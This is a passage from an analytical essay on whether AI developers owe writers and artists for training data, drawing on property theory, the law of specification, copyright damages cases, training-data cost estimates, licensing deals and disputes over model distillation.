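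The argument builds on a digital artist's post about bread. Bakers normally buy their wheat. In the artist's story, people have built robots that fly to a farmer's field, harvest the wheat without asking and deliver it to bakers, who then wonder why the farmer is angry when the bread is so good. Goetze combines this story with Locke's account of property:

1. Artists own their labour.
2. They mix it with things that anyone may use, such as ideas and techniques, and so come to own their pictures.
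3. Developers take the pictures without permission and make models from them.
4. A baker who makes a cake from stolen grain has no right to the cake, even though baking it took work.
5. So developers have no right to use the pictures to make models.

The artists' costs matter very little here, as in most versions of Locke's argument, because Goetze rejects the view that people earn property only through unpleasant labour.

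The usual reply is that copying leaves the owner with the original. If the baker had a machine that duplicated grain from a distance, the farmer would still have a full field. He might lose sales, since the baker would no longer buy from him and cheap cakes might win over his customers. But those losses depend on the market, while a farmer whose grain has been taken has a complaint regardless of the market.

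Goetze accepts that artists keep their pictures, but denies that theft requires a loss. On this account, theft is wrong because the thief uses what belongs to another person without her consent, and so fails to respect her. One objection is that artists study and imitate each other's work without asking. Goetze answers that they do so under a shared understanding. People who post pictures online expect other artists to learn from them, much as people who post personal news on Facebook expect their friends to read it but may not expect advertisers to use it. Goetze argues that no such understanding covered the collection of billions of pictures for training, so developers needed to ask.

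This is fairly persuasive for pictures that artists posted before they had heard of image generators. But nobody had agreed to search engines either when they first began copying web pages, and most people don't regard that as theft. Expectations also change, and an artist who posts a picture today probably knows that a company may train on it. Goetze could reply that someone who walks down a street known for pickpockets has not agreed to lose her wallet. She hasn't, but taking the wallet is wrong because she owns it, whatever she expects. The argument therefore still depends on whether an artist's ownership of a picture extends to training.

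Goetze also appeals to fairness. A human artist works slowly from a limited number of references. An image generator draws on its whole training set and can produce pictures very quickly, so artists lose income and opportunities while large technology companies gain. Goetze thinks this injustice would continue even if developers paid royalties. That may well be right, but the argument no longer depends on theft. A company could hire a thousand painters, pay them well, train a model only on their pictures, and put just as many illustrators out of work without stealing anything.

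### Shoemaker's case against the comparison with theft

Shoemaker imagines a popular digital artist, David Davidson, who discovers that fans are using the image generator Midjourney to make pictures in his style. One fan has commissioned him to draw Sherlock Holmes playing chess with Watson. The drawing takes him hours, and before he finishes, the fan posts a version that Midjourney made in seconds.

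David might complain that he is losing business. Shoemaker takes this seriously but compares it to a tailor's complaint about sewing machines. Many workers lose income to new technology, and it is hard to see why copyright should protect painters from this when nothing similar protected weavers. David might also object that he no longer controls what people depict in his style, but human imitators also take away that control, and copyright has never let an artist own a style.

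His remaining complaint is the closest to the creator's argument from cost. David spent years developing his style and finding an audience for it, and Midjourney paid nothing towards either. Shoemaker answers that copyright could prevent this free-riding only if it worked like a patent, which lets its owner stop other people from using an invention at all. In return, patents are hard to get: an invention must be new, useful and not obvious, and only 55.8% of the American applications filed between 1996 and 2005 led to a patent. Copyright arises automatically, even for a dull picture, and mainly restricts copying. If it restricted every use, artists would need licences for the pictures that had inspired them. Shoemaker expects that struggling artists would then pay the dominant sellers of culture far more than they received.

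Shoemaker also considers a narrower right that would apply only to AI training, and calls it ad hoc. On this view, the only reason to forbid a machine from doing what human artists may do is to protect artists from disruption.

That seems too quick, because scale can justify different rules for similar acts. A village might let anyone fish in its lake with a rod but ban trawlers. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* bases its case for a new right over training, which it calls a learnright, on the amount of information that AI systems can process. Shoemaker accepts that scale matters, comparing human artists to native plants, which compete with each other but also replenish the soil, and AI-made pictures to an invasive species that may destroy the ecosystem. But Shoemaker argues that this harm isn't theft, and the lake example supports that. The village bans trawlers because they may leave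 no fish in the lake, not because they steal fish that belong to the anglers. Shoemaker would rather see much more public funding for the arts than stronger copyright.

### Whether training is like human learning

Much of this dispute depends on a comparison with people. A student can read a thousand novels in a library, learn how dialogue works, and write a bestseller without paying any of the novelists. In *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault (2026) calls this the freedom to learn and argues that anyone with lawful access to information may read it, analyse it and build on it, with or without AI. The digital rights group EFF similarly argues that nobody needs permission to read a web page, whether by eye or with software. Perault's version covers only lawful access, so it does not protect a developer that downloads books from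 a pirate library.

giovanh (2025), in *Why training AI can't be IP theft*, adds that the ability to view a work and the ability to train on it can't be separated technically. If someone can see a picture on a screen, a computer already has the data. But giovanh acknowledges that the law could separate the two and let people look at a picture while forbidding them to train on it. What needs explaining is why it should.

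Calling training "learning" doesn't settle whether it turns works into a new product. The Prindle Institute (2024) warns that people who defend AI by saying that it listens, studies and learns are using words for what humans, or at least beings with moral status, do. Nobody minds when a person studies a painting, but that may be because of how we regard people, not because extracting patterns from paintings is always harmless.

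James McIntyre's *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026) tries to find a right that would limit training without limiting human learners. According to Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, McIntyre defines learning as extracting patterns from information, which both people and models do. McIntyre doubts that any difference in how they do it matters morally, and so looks for a difference in their rights. One of McIntyre's arguments goes like this:

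1. Suppose creators had a right, like a patent owner's, to forbid any use of their works.
2. When a person learns from a work, her freedom of thought usually outweighs that right.
3. An AI model has no moral status, so it has no freedom of thought.
4. Nothing therefore outweighs the creator's right when a developer trains a model.

McIntyre ultimately doubts that authors have such a broad right at all. The argument also leaves out the people who use the machine. When a blind woman has software read a web page aloud, she has freedom of thought even though the software does not. A developer could say the same about scientists who use a model to search papers, but it would have to show that training serves their thinking closely enough for that freedom to cover it.

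McIntyre prefers another argument, which compares websites to art galleries. A gallery can let visitors look at its paintings and still forbid photography. Similarly, a website's owner can admit human readers and block programs that collect training data. This argument doesn't require creators to own anything as broad as a patent. But the right belongs to whoever runs the gallery, even if they paid nothing for the paintings and the painter spent years on them.

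McIntyre expects creators to negotiate with the sites that show their work, but Bozenhard thinks most are too weak to do so. Only a few famous artists have much influence over an important gallery or platform. Meta has trained AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to refuse. An illustrator there who finds her clients through Instagram must either let Meta use her pictures or give up her audience.

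Bozenhard's own answer is that people are responsible for how they use other people's work and models are not. Critics can praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer's *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*, and blame a plagiarist for taking credit or a fan-fiction writer for adding nothing interesting. Someone who reads a book of misogynistic jokes might have to explain why. Bozenhard calls this "inspirational responsibility" and argues that it supports attribution, originality and trust among creators. If machines that can't be held responsible take over the borrowing, all three may decay. On this view, society has a reason to restrict AI training, and that reason doesn't apply to human learning.

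But a person or company always decides to train a model. A photocopier can't answer for what it copies either, but the person who used it can. Bozenhard considers this objection and suggests that responsibility for training data may be spread among too many people. That is a problem for some decisions, but not obviously for the main ones. A company can explain why it used a pirate library, or why it ignored a request not to copy a website. Bozenhard also leaves open what sort of property right would follow from inspirational responsibility. A duty to credit sources would fit the idea at least as well as a right to forbid training.

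The most important difference may be the practical one that Goetze and Shoemaker both describe. The student needs years to read her thousand novels and then becomes one more novelist, while a developer can copy millions of books and sell the resulting model to everyone who might have hired a writer. This is a reason to treat training differently, but the strength of that reason depends on how training affects writers' income, not on the nature of learning.

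### Who owns a thing made from someone else's materials

The baker with the stolen grain is an example of an old legal problem called specification, in which one person makes a new thing from another's materials and both claim it. Two schools of Roman jurists disagreed about who owned wine made from someone else's grapes. The Sabinians gave it to the owner of the grapes, since it could not have been made without them. The Proculians gave it to the winemaker, because the wine did not exist, and so had no owner, until he made it.

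In the sixth century, the emperor Justinian adopted a compromise. A new thing belonged to the owner of the materials if it could be turned back into them, and otherwise to its maker. A silver cup went to the owner of the silver, because a smith could melt it down, while wine went to the winemaker. The owner of the grapes could still sue a thief for their value.

The best-known American case is *Wetherbee v. Green*, in which Justice Thomas Cooley wrote the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in 1871. George Wetherbee had cut timber on land that belonged to Green and two others, and had made it into barrel hoops. Wetherbee said he had bought the timber from a man named Sumner, whom a record of land titles listed as Green's co-owner, but Sumner had already sold his share. The standing timber was worth $25, by Wetherbee's account, and the hoops were worth nearly $700. The landowners sued to get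 the hoops.

Cooley thought it would be wrong to give the landowners the hoops if Wetherbee had made an honest mistake. They would receive 28 times what they had lost, and Wetherbee would pay a heavy penalty for something he hadn't meant to do. The trial court had refused to hear his evidence, so the Michigan court ordered a new trial. If he could show that he had acted in good faith, he would keep the hoops, and the landowners could claim damages for the timber.

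Cooley also rejected tests that depend on physical change. Older authorities held that malt made from another person's grain belonged to the maker but that shoes made from another person's leather did not, a distinction that is hard to explain. Cooley preferred to compare the value of the labour with the value of the materials. The maker of a church organ should keep it even if the owner of the wood can still recognise a plank, because the labour has "swallowed up" the value of the wood. But if a complete transformation adds very little value, giving the product to the owner of the materials may cause no hardship.

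| Rule | Silver made into a cup | Grapes made into wine | $25 of timber made into $700 of hoops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabinians | Owner of the silver | Owner of the grapes | Owner of the timber |
| Proculians | Smith | Winemaker | Hoop maker |
| Justinian | Owner of the silver | Winemaker | Hoop maker |
| Cooley | Depends mainly on the value added | Depends mainly on the value added | Hoop maker, if he acted in good faith |

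Who owns the new product depends largely on whether the maker acted in good faith. Cooley discusses a New York case in which someone knowingly took another's corn and made it into whisky, and the court gave the whisky to the owner of the corn. The English jurist Blackstone stated the rule without a good-faith condition, so that a person who made bread from another's wheat kept the bread and paid for the wheat. Goetze's claim that the baker has no right to the cake therefore fits the strict rule for deliberate takers, but not Blackstone's version or the rule for a baker who honestly thought the grain was his.

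People who work on someone else's property by honest mistake usually get nothing for their labour. In *Isle Royale Mining Co. v. Hertin* (1877), people had mistakenly cut cordwood on a neighbour's land. The neighbour took the wood, and the Michigan court did not make the neighbour pay for the cutting. Wetherbee's case is an exception for changes so large that letting the owner of the materials keep the result would be grossly unfair.

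### How far the rule fits AI training

At first sight, specification favours developers. Nobody can turn a model back into the library it was trained on, so under Justinian's rule the developers would own it. A model is also worth far more than one novel, so Cooley's comparison seems to favour them even more strongly.

But the rule settles a conflict that training does not create, since the novelist still has her novel after the developer has its model. Wetherbee and the landowners could not both have the hoops, and the trees were gone. Cooley quotes an earlier judge who explained that the owner of the original materials can't follow them into the new product because the law treats them as destroyed.

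The comparison of values also depends on whether a court measures the works one at a time or all together. This problem did not arise with Wetherbee's timber because it all came from the same owners. If a hundred landowners had each lost one tree to a shipbuilder, it would be odd to dismiss each loss because a single tree is worth little compared with a ship.

Developers generally know that other people own the works, but they can claim good faith by saying that they honestly believed the law allowed training. This somewhat resembles Wetherbee's belief that Sumner could sell him the timber. The claim would be more convincing from a developer that bought its books and took legal advice than from one that knowingly used a pirate library. But a developer's mistake would be about what the law permits, rather than about who owned the property, as Wetherbee's was, and courts tend to be less forgiving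 of mistakes about the law.

The compensation rule carries over best to training. Wetherbee could keep the hoops but still owed the landowners something for the timber, so making a new product changed their claim without ending it. Under the same rule, a developer would keep its model but owe something for the works used to train it.

Compensation would depend on what the owner lost, not on what the work cost to create. If the landowners had spent $300 planting and tending those trees, they would still have lost only $25 of timber. The loss is harder to measure for a novel, because the novelist still has the novel. It might be the price of a copy, the fee for a training licence, or the sales she lost.

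### What copyright gives a copier who invests

Copyright law has a way of dealing with someone who copies a work and adds a great deal to it. The clearest example is the case behind the 20% award mentioned earlier. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer (MGM) based its film *Letty Lynton* partly on a play, *Dishonored Lady*. The play drew on the 1857 trial of Madeleine Smith in Scotland for the murder of her lover, and anyone could use those facts. MGM also bought the film rights to a novel about the same trial. MGM negotiated to buy the play for $30,000, but the deal fell through, and it used material from the play anyway.

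In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation*, Judge Learned Hand (1936) held that MGM had infringed copyright, even though it had paid for the stars, directors, scenery and everything else that went into its film. He remarked that a plagiarist can't excuse the wrong by pointing out how much of the work is original. The court also ordered MGM to stop showing the film.

MGM's contribution did matter when the courts decided how much it owed. The film made a net profit of $587,604. The trial judge thought that anything above 25% would give the playwrights money that had nothing to do with their play but, feeling bound by an earlier decision, awarded them all of it. The appeals court reduced their share to 20%. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corp.* (1940) upheld that share, about $117,500.

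Hughes reasoned that the Copyright Act gave the owner the profits from the infringement, and that awarding more would be a penalty. MGM's experts attributed between 5% and 12% of the film's receipts to the play, and one thought the play had contributed nothing. Exhibitors had booked the film on its star's name before it had a title. The appeals court chose 20% because it wanted a figure that could not be too low.

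The courts gave MGM credit only for what it had "bought and paid for", such as the actors, the scenery and the general overhead, and not for its standing in the industry. The copier's spending does count in this part of the law. But the courts set the playwrights' share by asking what had brought people into cinemas, not simply by adding up what each side had spent, so an expensive set that nobody noticed should not have reduced that share by much.

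The playwrights' lawyers reasonably objected that MGM would benefit from the same spending twice. It had already subtracted its production costs to calculate the net profit, and it would then keep 80% of that profit because of what it had paid for. But the subtraction returns the money MGM spent, while the 80% is what that money earned. An investor normally expects both. Whether someone who deliberately copied should get both is a separate question, and the lawyers cited a case that denied a deliberate trespasser credit for costs. The Supreme Court was not persuaded, so MGM did better than the man who turned stolen corn into whisky, who lost all the whisky.

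The lawyers also warned that studios would have little reason to contract with authors if they could copy first and keep 80% of the gains. Suppose MGM had known it would make this profit and owe $117,500 if it lost in court. Ignoring legal fees and the order to stop showing the film, copying would have been cheaper than paying $30,000 whenever the chance of losing was below about 26%. A remedy that compensates the owner fairly after a lawsuit may therefore give companies too little reason to ask permission first.

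*Sheldon* separates liability (whether someone broke the law) from remedy (what a court orders them to do about it), while the new-product argument mixes the two. A developer can't avoid liability just by showing that it spent a lot on engineers and computers, although in the United States it can still argue that its use is transformative. If a court finds that the developer infringed, its investment can help show that most of the model's profits came from something other than the creator's work.

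Even then, *Sheldon* would be hard to apply. A developer that loses money has no profits to divide, however useful the works were, so creators would have to seek damages instead. The appeals court could also be generous to the playwrights because there was only one play. If a model were trained on ten million books and a court gave each author one-thousandth of one percent of the profits, to avoid giving anyone too little, the awards would total a hundred times the developer's profits.

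## Comparing the costs of writers and of AI developers

The courts in *Sheldon* divided a film's profits without asking what the play had cost to write. Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated this cost for the text used to train language models in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*. They argue that paying the people who wrote the text should be a developer's largest expense, because writing it took far more labour than training the model.

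### What it would cost to write the text again

Kandpal and Raffel compared the developer's cost with the writers' cost for each of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. For the developer's cost, they used estimates that add up the hardware, the electricity and, for a few models, the engineers' pay. For the writers' cost, they used the dataset's replacement cost, meaning what people would be paid to write it again. Most developers disclose only the size of their datasets, so Kandpal and Raffel based the replacement cost on the number of words and did not account for quality.

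They assumed that the writers would type 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, for $3.85 an hour. That wage is the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. The cost of a word is then

$3.85 ÷ (30 × 60) ≈ $0.0021,

or about 0.21 cents. A 70,000-word novel costs $150, and ten trillion words cost about $21 billion.

Kandpal and Raffel deliberately underestimated these figures, so that more realistic ones would only strengthen their conclusion. By their method, their own paper should have taken about two hours to write, but they admit in a footnote that it took considerably longer. They also checked the method against the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Their estimate for its 40 million words was $85,560, but the fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing, which is nearly 400 times as much, or about 80 cents a word.

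Even at the low rate, the text for every model cost at least ten times as much as the training. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 1,000 times. The ratio was about 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 6,000 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which is well above that range.

One developer can have a higher ratio than another because it spent less on training, even if it used no more of the writers' work. If two developers each use the same ten trillion words, and one spends $71 million on training while the other spends $3.6 million, their ratios are about 300 and 6,000.

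The ratio is probably lower for the most expensive recent models. Leading developers now spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and sometimes billions, according to Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* (2026). A $2 billion training run on ten trillion words would have a ratio of about 11. Kandpal and Raffel expected datasets to grow about as fast as training costs, which would have kept the ratio fairly steady. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that developers are running out of fresh public text and increasingly add synthetic data produced by AI models.

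As part of their argument, developers point to how much they spend on turning works into a model. The estimate puts the writers' costs much higher, at least for the models in the study.

### Whether developers owe that much

Kandpal and Raffel go further and treat replacement cost as a measure of what developers owe. But the cost of replacing something isn't necessarily what its users owe for it. A fisherman who steers by a church tower avoids the cost of building a landmark, which might be a million dollars, but nobody thinks he owes the parish that much.

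Replacement cost may not measure what the developer saved. A developer that had to pay for every word would use fewer. It could start with openly licensed collections, which contain hundreds of billions to trillions of words. It could also reuse text, since Kandpal and Raffel cite research in which models trained four times on the same data lost little quality. With that much reuse, 2.5 trillion new words might train a model about as well as ten trillion, for about $5.3 billion. But people typing without pause for $3.85 an hour would not produce anything like a chemistry textbook, so an equally useful dataset might cost far more than $21 billion.

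Most of this text also exists for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose a dentist writes a blog post about gum disease to attract patients. The dentist bore the cost of writing it before any developer copied it, and fees from new patients may have covered that cost. On the incentive theory, the dentist needs no further payment, because the post would have appeared anyway. A novelist who lives by selling books has a better case for payment, at least for her next book.

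Kandpal and Raffel discuss a similar objection, that a software engineer who wins a promotion by applying a free blog post owes the blogger nothing. A supporter of payment could answer that AI developers gain on a scale no blogger could have expected, so fairness requires them to share. That may be right, but this argument bases the payment on the developer's gain, which could be large even if the post took ten minutes to write.

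Counting words also assigns 70,000 words of spam the same value as a novel of that length. Kandpal and Raffel recognise the problem and suggest that payments could depend on how much each text improves the model. To measure this exactly, a developer would remove one text, train the model again, and measure how much less likely the new model was to produce the same output. Doing this for ten million books would require ten million extra training runs, so researchers use approximations.

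Even with a perfect measurement of this kind, most writers would receive almost nothing, because one book among millions adds so little. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) suggests that developers are really paying for a whole collection or access to it.

Some of the approximations use a method from game theory, the Shapley value, which also deals with the earlier problem of five people lifting a car for $100. The method takes every order in which the five could arrive and averages the value each person adds on arrival. The car moves only when the fifth person arrives, and each person is fifth in a fifth of the orders, so each gets a share of $20. The shares add up to $100 instead of $500. If ten million equally useful books together added $1 billion to the value of a model, each book's share would be $100, whether it took three weeks or three years to write.

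AI is also making some text cheaper to replace. Goldstein and Salib put the price of a poem at about one cent. If the poem has 100 words, ten trillion words would cost $1 billion at that rate, about a twentieth of Kandpal and Raffel's figure. If developers owed replacement cost, they would owe writers less as their models got better at writing.

Writers can fairly object that any model that replaces them learned to write from their text. AI-written text is also a poor substitute for some human work. A model can write another essay on friendship, but it can't report what happened in a courtroom this morning unless someone was there to record it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* mentions that some developers pay very well for fresh, high-quality data.

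### What developers pay for licences

Actual licence prices are higher than Kandpal and Raffel's estimate for books, but they don't follow the cost of making the works. Publishers Weekly (2024) reported that HarperCollins had licensed some of its older nonfiction books for AI training at $5,000 per book for three years. The author and publisher split the money equally, and the deal covers only authors who agree to it. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) maps 78 deals and gives the same price for books, along with prices for music and video.

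| Work | Price for training | Cost of making it |
|---|---|---|
| A 70,000-word book | $5,000 for three years | $150 by Kandpal and Raffel's method; three years and $4,000 for the novelist in the earlier example |
| A song | €0.30 to €2 | One hour and $500 for the songwriter in the earlier example |
| A two-hour film | $120 to $480, at $1 to $4 a minute | $80 million for an expensive film |

The price for a book is 33 times the writing cost calculated with Kandpal and Raffel's method, even though the buyer gets only three years' use and the author can go on selling the book. But the author's $2,500 is less than the $4,000 that the novelist spent on editing and a cover alone. The video price probably applies to ordinary footage, since no studio would license an $80 million film for $480.

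How much a developer will pay for a licence depends on its alternatives. The Bookseller's *Apple accused of scanning physical books for AI training* describes court documents alleging that Apple expanded a project to buy and scan printed books after finding this cheaper than licensing e-books. If buying and scanning a book costs $20, a developer that thinks scanning is legal has little reason to pay $5,000 to license it. Licence prices therefore depend partly on what developers think the law allows, which makes them weak evidence of what the law ought to require. The same is true of the roughly $3,000 a book that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*.

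The money also doesn't always reach the people who did the work. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) lists a $60 million licence between Google and Reddit, a discussion site whose users write the posts. Reddit has its own costs to recover, but they are for running the site rather than writing the posts.

Large deals may also be unusual. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the publisher Man of Many, calls News Corp's agreement with OpenAI an exception. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, says in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that such deals are becoming less likely to cover training. The prices above may therefore be a poor guide to what developers will pay for training in future.

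### Whether developers could afford to pay

Kandpal and Raffel compared the estimated cost of the training text with the annual revenue of ten organisations. The cost was more than 10% of revenue for eight of them, and more than total revenue for three. They concluded that even at this very low rate, only the wealthiest companies could pay writers.

The wealthiest companies have since become much wealthier. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the documents Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and about $131 billion on hand, and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Paying $21 billion for ten trillion words would take less than four months of revenue at that rate, or under 3% of the computing commitments. Anthropic could afford this, but no company could pay the $8 trillion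 those words would cost at the *Britannica*'s 80 cents a word.

A university or a new company still couldn't afford $21 billion. Kandpal and Raffel acknowledge the objection that compulsory payment might therefore strengthen the companies that already dominate AI. They suggest royalties as one alternative, because a developer would then pay more only as it earned more.

Royalties would be easier to afford, but they would be small. Paying writers 1% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have cost $168 million. Divided equally among ten trillion words, that comes to $1.18 for a 70,000-word novel for the quarter. At 10% of revenue, the novelist would get about $47 a year.

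### Developers' complaints about distillation

Developers also object when others benefit from their spending, such as when a competitor distills their model. In distillation, someone sends a model a large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains another model to answer in the same way. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

OpenAI began raising the matter privately with US officials after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, using the same verb that the New York Times had used about OpenAI.

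Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic said that distillation lets competitors acquire abilities "at a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently.

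In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) report another complaint by Anthropic, made in June against the Chinese company Alibaba. They quote Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who replied that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* reports that by late October, US agencies had accused six Chinese companies and Anthropic had named seven.

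Developers mostly rely on their contracts. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let customers own Claude's answers but forbid them to use the service to train competing AI models. OpenAI has a similar rule. American developers enforce these terms against each other too. The Deep View, a newsletter about AI, reported in 2025 that Anthropic had accused OpenAI of breaking its terms. OpenAI said it had only been running industry-standard tests.

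Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives both safety and cost as reasons for the rule. The company's objection to customers "using our infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors" is very close to the creator's argument.

*You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* compares Anthropic's complaint to those of authors and artists. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) makes a similar charge against the US government. On 1 September 2026, the Department of Justice argued in the Times' lawsuit that training on copyrighted text is fair use. About a week later, other federal agencies condemned Chinese companies for training on the output of American models.

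### Whether developers can consistently object

DeepSeek could use the developer's argument against creators to defend training on Claude's answers. The answers do nothing by themselves, DeepSeek adds its own labour and capital, and the result is a different model. If that is enough to reject a novelist's claim, it is also enough to reject Anthropic's. A developer therefore can't consistently hold that training costs deserve protection simply because they are high, while denying that protection to creators whose costs are also high.

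American law doesn't protect either cost for its own sake. As Monash Lens points out, *Feist* applies to the billions spent on a model as much as to the work behind a telephone directory. But a developer can object to distillation for other reasons.

Anthropic's customers agree not to train competing models, while most authors have no contract with the developers that train on their books. Anthropic also says the Chinese companies used fake accounts to get around its ban on commercial use in China. These complaints about breach of contract would be just as strong if Claude had cost $10 to train, so someone can accept them and still reject the creator's argument from cost.

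However, a developer that relies on this answer should also respect other people's terms. Websites can forbid automated copying in their terms of use, and many use a file called robots.txt to ask that developers' software not access their pages. Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that developers routinely ignore these requests. Whether such a request amounts to a contract is a separate legal question, but a developer can hardly say that ignoring one is harmless while insisting that others follow its own terms.

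Contracts also give developers only limited protection. Monash Lens notes that they bind only the people who agree to them, and that a developer may struggle to prove who was behind thousands of accounts. If a customer posts Claude's answers online and a stranger trains on them, the stranger may not have broken any agreement.

A distilled model can compete directly with the original model by doing the same job for the same customers, while a chatbot rarely replaces one particular novel. The majority in the Associated Press case relied on a similar distinction. Anthropic's rules partly follow this distinction, since customers may train a tool that sorts reviews by mood but not a general-purpose chatbot.

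Developers could consistently hold that direct competition is what makes copying wrong, but they would then have to concede something to publishers. The Media Copilot describes chatbots that summarise publishers' articles, often without the reader visiting the publisher's site. On that view, a newspaper whose articles are summarised this way has much the same complaint as Anthropic.

An author publishes a book, but Anthropic lets people use Claude without giving them the model itself. Mondaq, a legal news site, describes the theory that what a model has learned is a trade secret that its owner spent billions of dollars on computing to develop and chose not to release. But trade secret law generally lets competitors study how a publicly available product behaves. Authors and publishers also control access to books by charging for them, and a developer that downloads books from a pirate library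 bypasses that control.

DeepSeek may have paid for more of what it used than some developers did. Anthropic found that the DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods, which suggests that DeepSeek paid for at least some of Claude's answers. If so, it is like a developer that buys a book and trains on it without permission.

Anthropic's post focuses most on the danger that distilled models will lack safeguards, such as those that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons. This danger is a reason to restrict distillation but not training on novels, regardless of what the models or the novels cost to make.

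A novelist who bases her claim on authorship can consistently say that AI developers should pay her and that DeepSeek owes Anthropic nothing, because she wrote original sentences and most copyright offices have refused to treat AI output as the work of a human author. But if she says that developers owe her because her book was expensive to write, she has to accept that DeepSeek owes Anthropic something for the cost of training Claude.

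She could add that most of this money should go to writers. If claims were proportional to cost, and Kandpal and Raffel's ratio of 300 to 1 for GPT-4 also held for Claude, writers would be entitled to about 99.7% of whatever DeepSeek paid. Anthropic could object that the writers' costs were sunk and mostly had nothing to do with AI, but the cost of training Claude was also sunk by the time DeepSeek started asking it questions.

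A developer might instead argue from incentives that nobody will pay for the next model if rivals can copy it cheaply. This is a better argument, because it concerns costs a company can still choose to avoid. Copying can also be very fast. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

But the argument needs the same kind of evidence that creators need. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict AI models further. EconoTimes notes that the accusations don't measure distillation's role in China's AI industry as a whole. Anthropic's revenue grew about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, and its computing commitments suggest that it still expects new models to pay for themselves.

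## Whether unpaid training reduces the making of new works

Writers can make the same argument about their next books that developers make about their next models. If writers expect developers to use their work for free, they may write less. Under the incentive theory, the cost of writing matters to the rules on training only if writers do write less for this reason.

### Which works a training fee would bring about

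In the earlier example, each book earned $50,000 towards its creation cost. Suppose developers also pay $1,000 for every book they train on, and authors know this before they start writing.

| Creation cost | Without the fee | With the fee |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | Written | Written |
| $50,600 | Not written, because it would lose $600 | Written |
| $100,000 | Not written, because it would lose $50,000 | Not written, because it would lose $49,000 |

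The fee leads authors to write only those additional books that would otherwise lose $1,000 or less. Suppose authors are considering a thousand books, with costs spread evenly between $0 and $100,000. They write 500 without the fee and 510 with it. Developers pay $510,000, or $51,000 for each of the ten additional books, and nearly all of it goes to authors who would have written anyway. Those authors are better off, but the fee does little to increase the number of books.

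The fee would have a much larger effect if many books were close to breaking even. If 200 of the thousand cost between $50,000 and $51,000, the fee could lead to all 200 being made. Peukert's study for the European Parliament, *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), lists the cost of producing additional works among the things economists know too little about.

Payment for an old book can also matter if the author has no other way to fund the next one. Peukert mentions that income from existing works may pay for new ones. A novelist probably can't get a bank loan for an unwritten novel, so $1,000 for her last book might cover the final month of work on the next. But a $1,000 grant would help her just as much.

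### Lost fees and lost sales

Besides losing a training fee, a writer can lose readers to books made with AI. Suppose a thriller costs $40,000 to write and would sell 5,000 copies at $10 each, but competition from AI-made thrillers cuts its expected sales to 3,500. It would then earn only $35,000, so its author doesn't write it. A $1,000 training fee would still leave her $4,000 short.

A thriller writer who loses sales to AI-written thrillers would lose the same sales if the developer had trained only on other people's thrillers and had paid for all of them. Refusing permission wouldn't help her unless so many other authors also refused that the AI wrote noticeably worse thrillers.

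Paying for training could even cost some creators more of their sales. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, model a website like a stock photo library. It sells two photographers' pictures and also sells pictures from an AI model trained on them. Photographers leave if their income doesn't cover the cost of taking part, and they take their training data with them. Without payment for training, the photographer with the lower-quality pictures stays only if

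*αDP* ≥ *F*,

where *D* is how many pictures she sells, *P* is the price, *α* is her share of the income and *F* is her cost of taking part. If the website has to share its AI income equally between the two photographers, she stays if

*α*(*DP* + ½*D*<sub>AI</sub>*P*<sub>AI</sub>) ≥ *F*.

When the website doesn't pay her for training, it has to keep her sales up or lose her pictures as training data, so it keeps the price of human pictures fairly low. Once it pays her for training, that income alone can cover her costs. The website then raises the price of human pictures, customers switch to AI pictures, and she sells nothing. The AI pictures have the same quality and price in both cases.

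Both photographers earn more under the payment rule, even the one who no longer sells anything. Customers and the website do worse.

This result depends on the company setting the price of human works and losing the training data when a creator leaves. It fits a stock photo library much better than OpenAI, which doesn't set the price of novels. Luo and colleagues also hold the quality of the photographers' work fixed, so their model doesn't predict whether a photographer without customers would keep taking good pictures.

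### When training should need permission

Gans assumes that developers use too many works to negotiate with each owner before training. The law can then either let developers use all the works or, in effect, stop them from using any.

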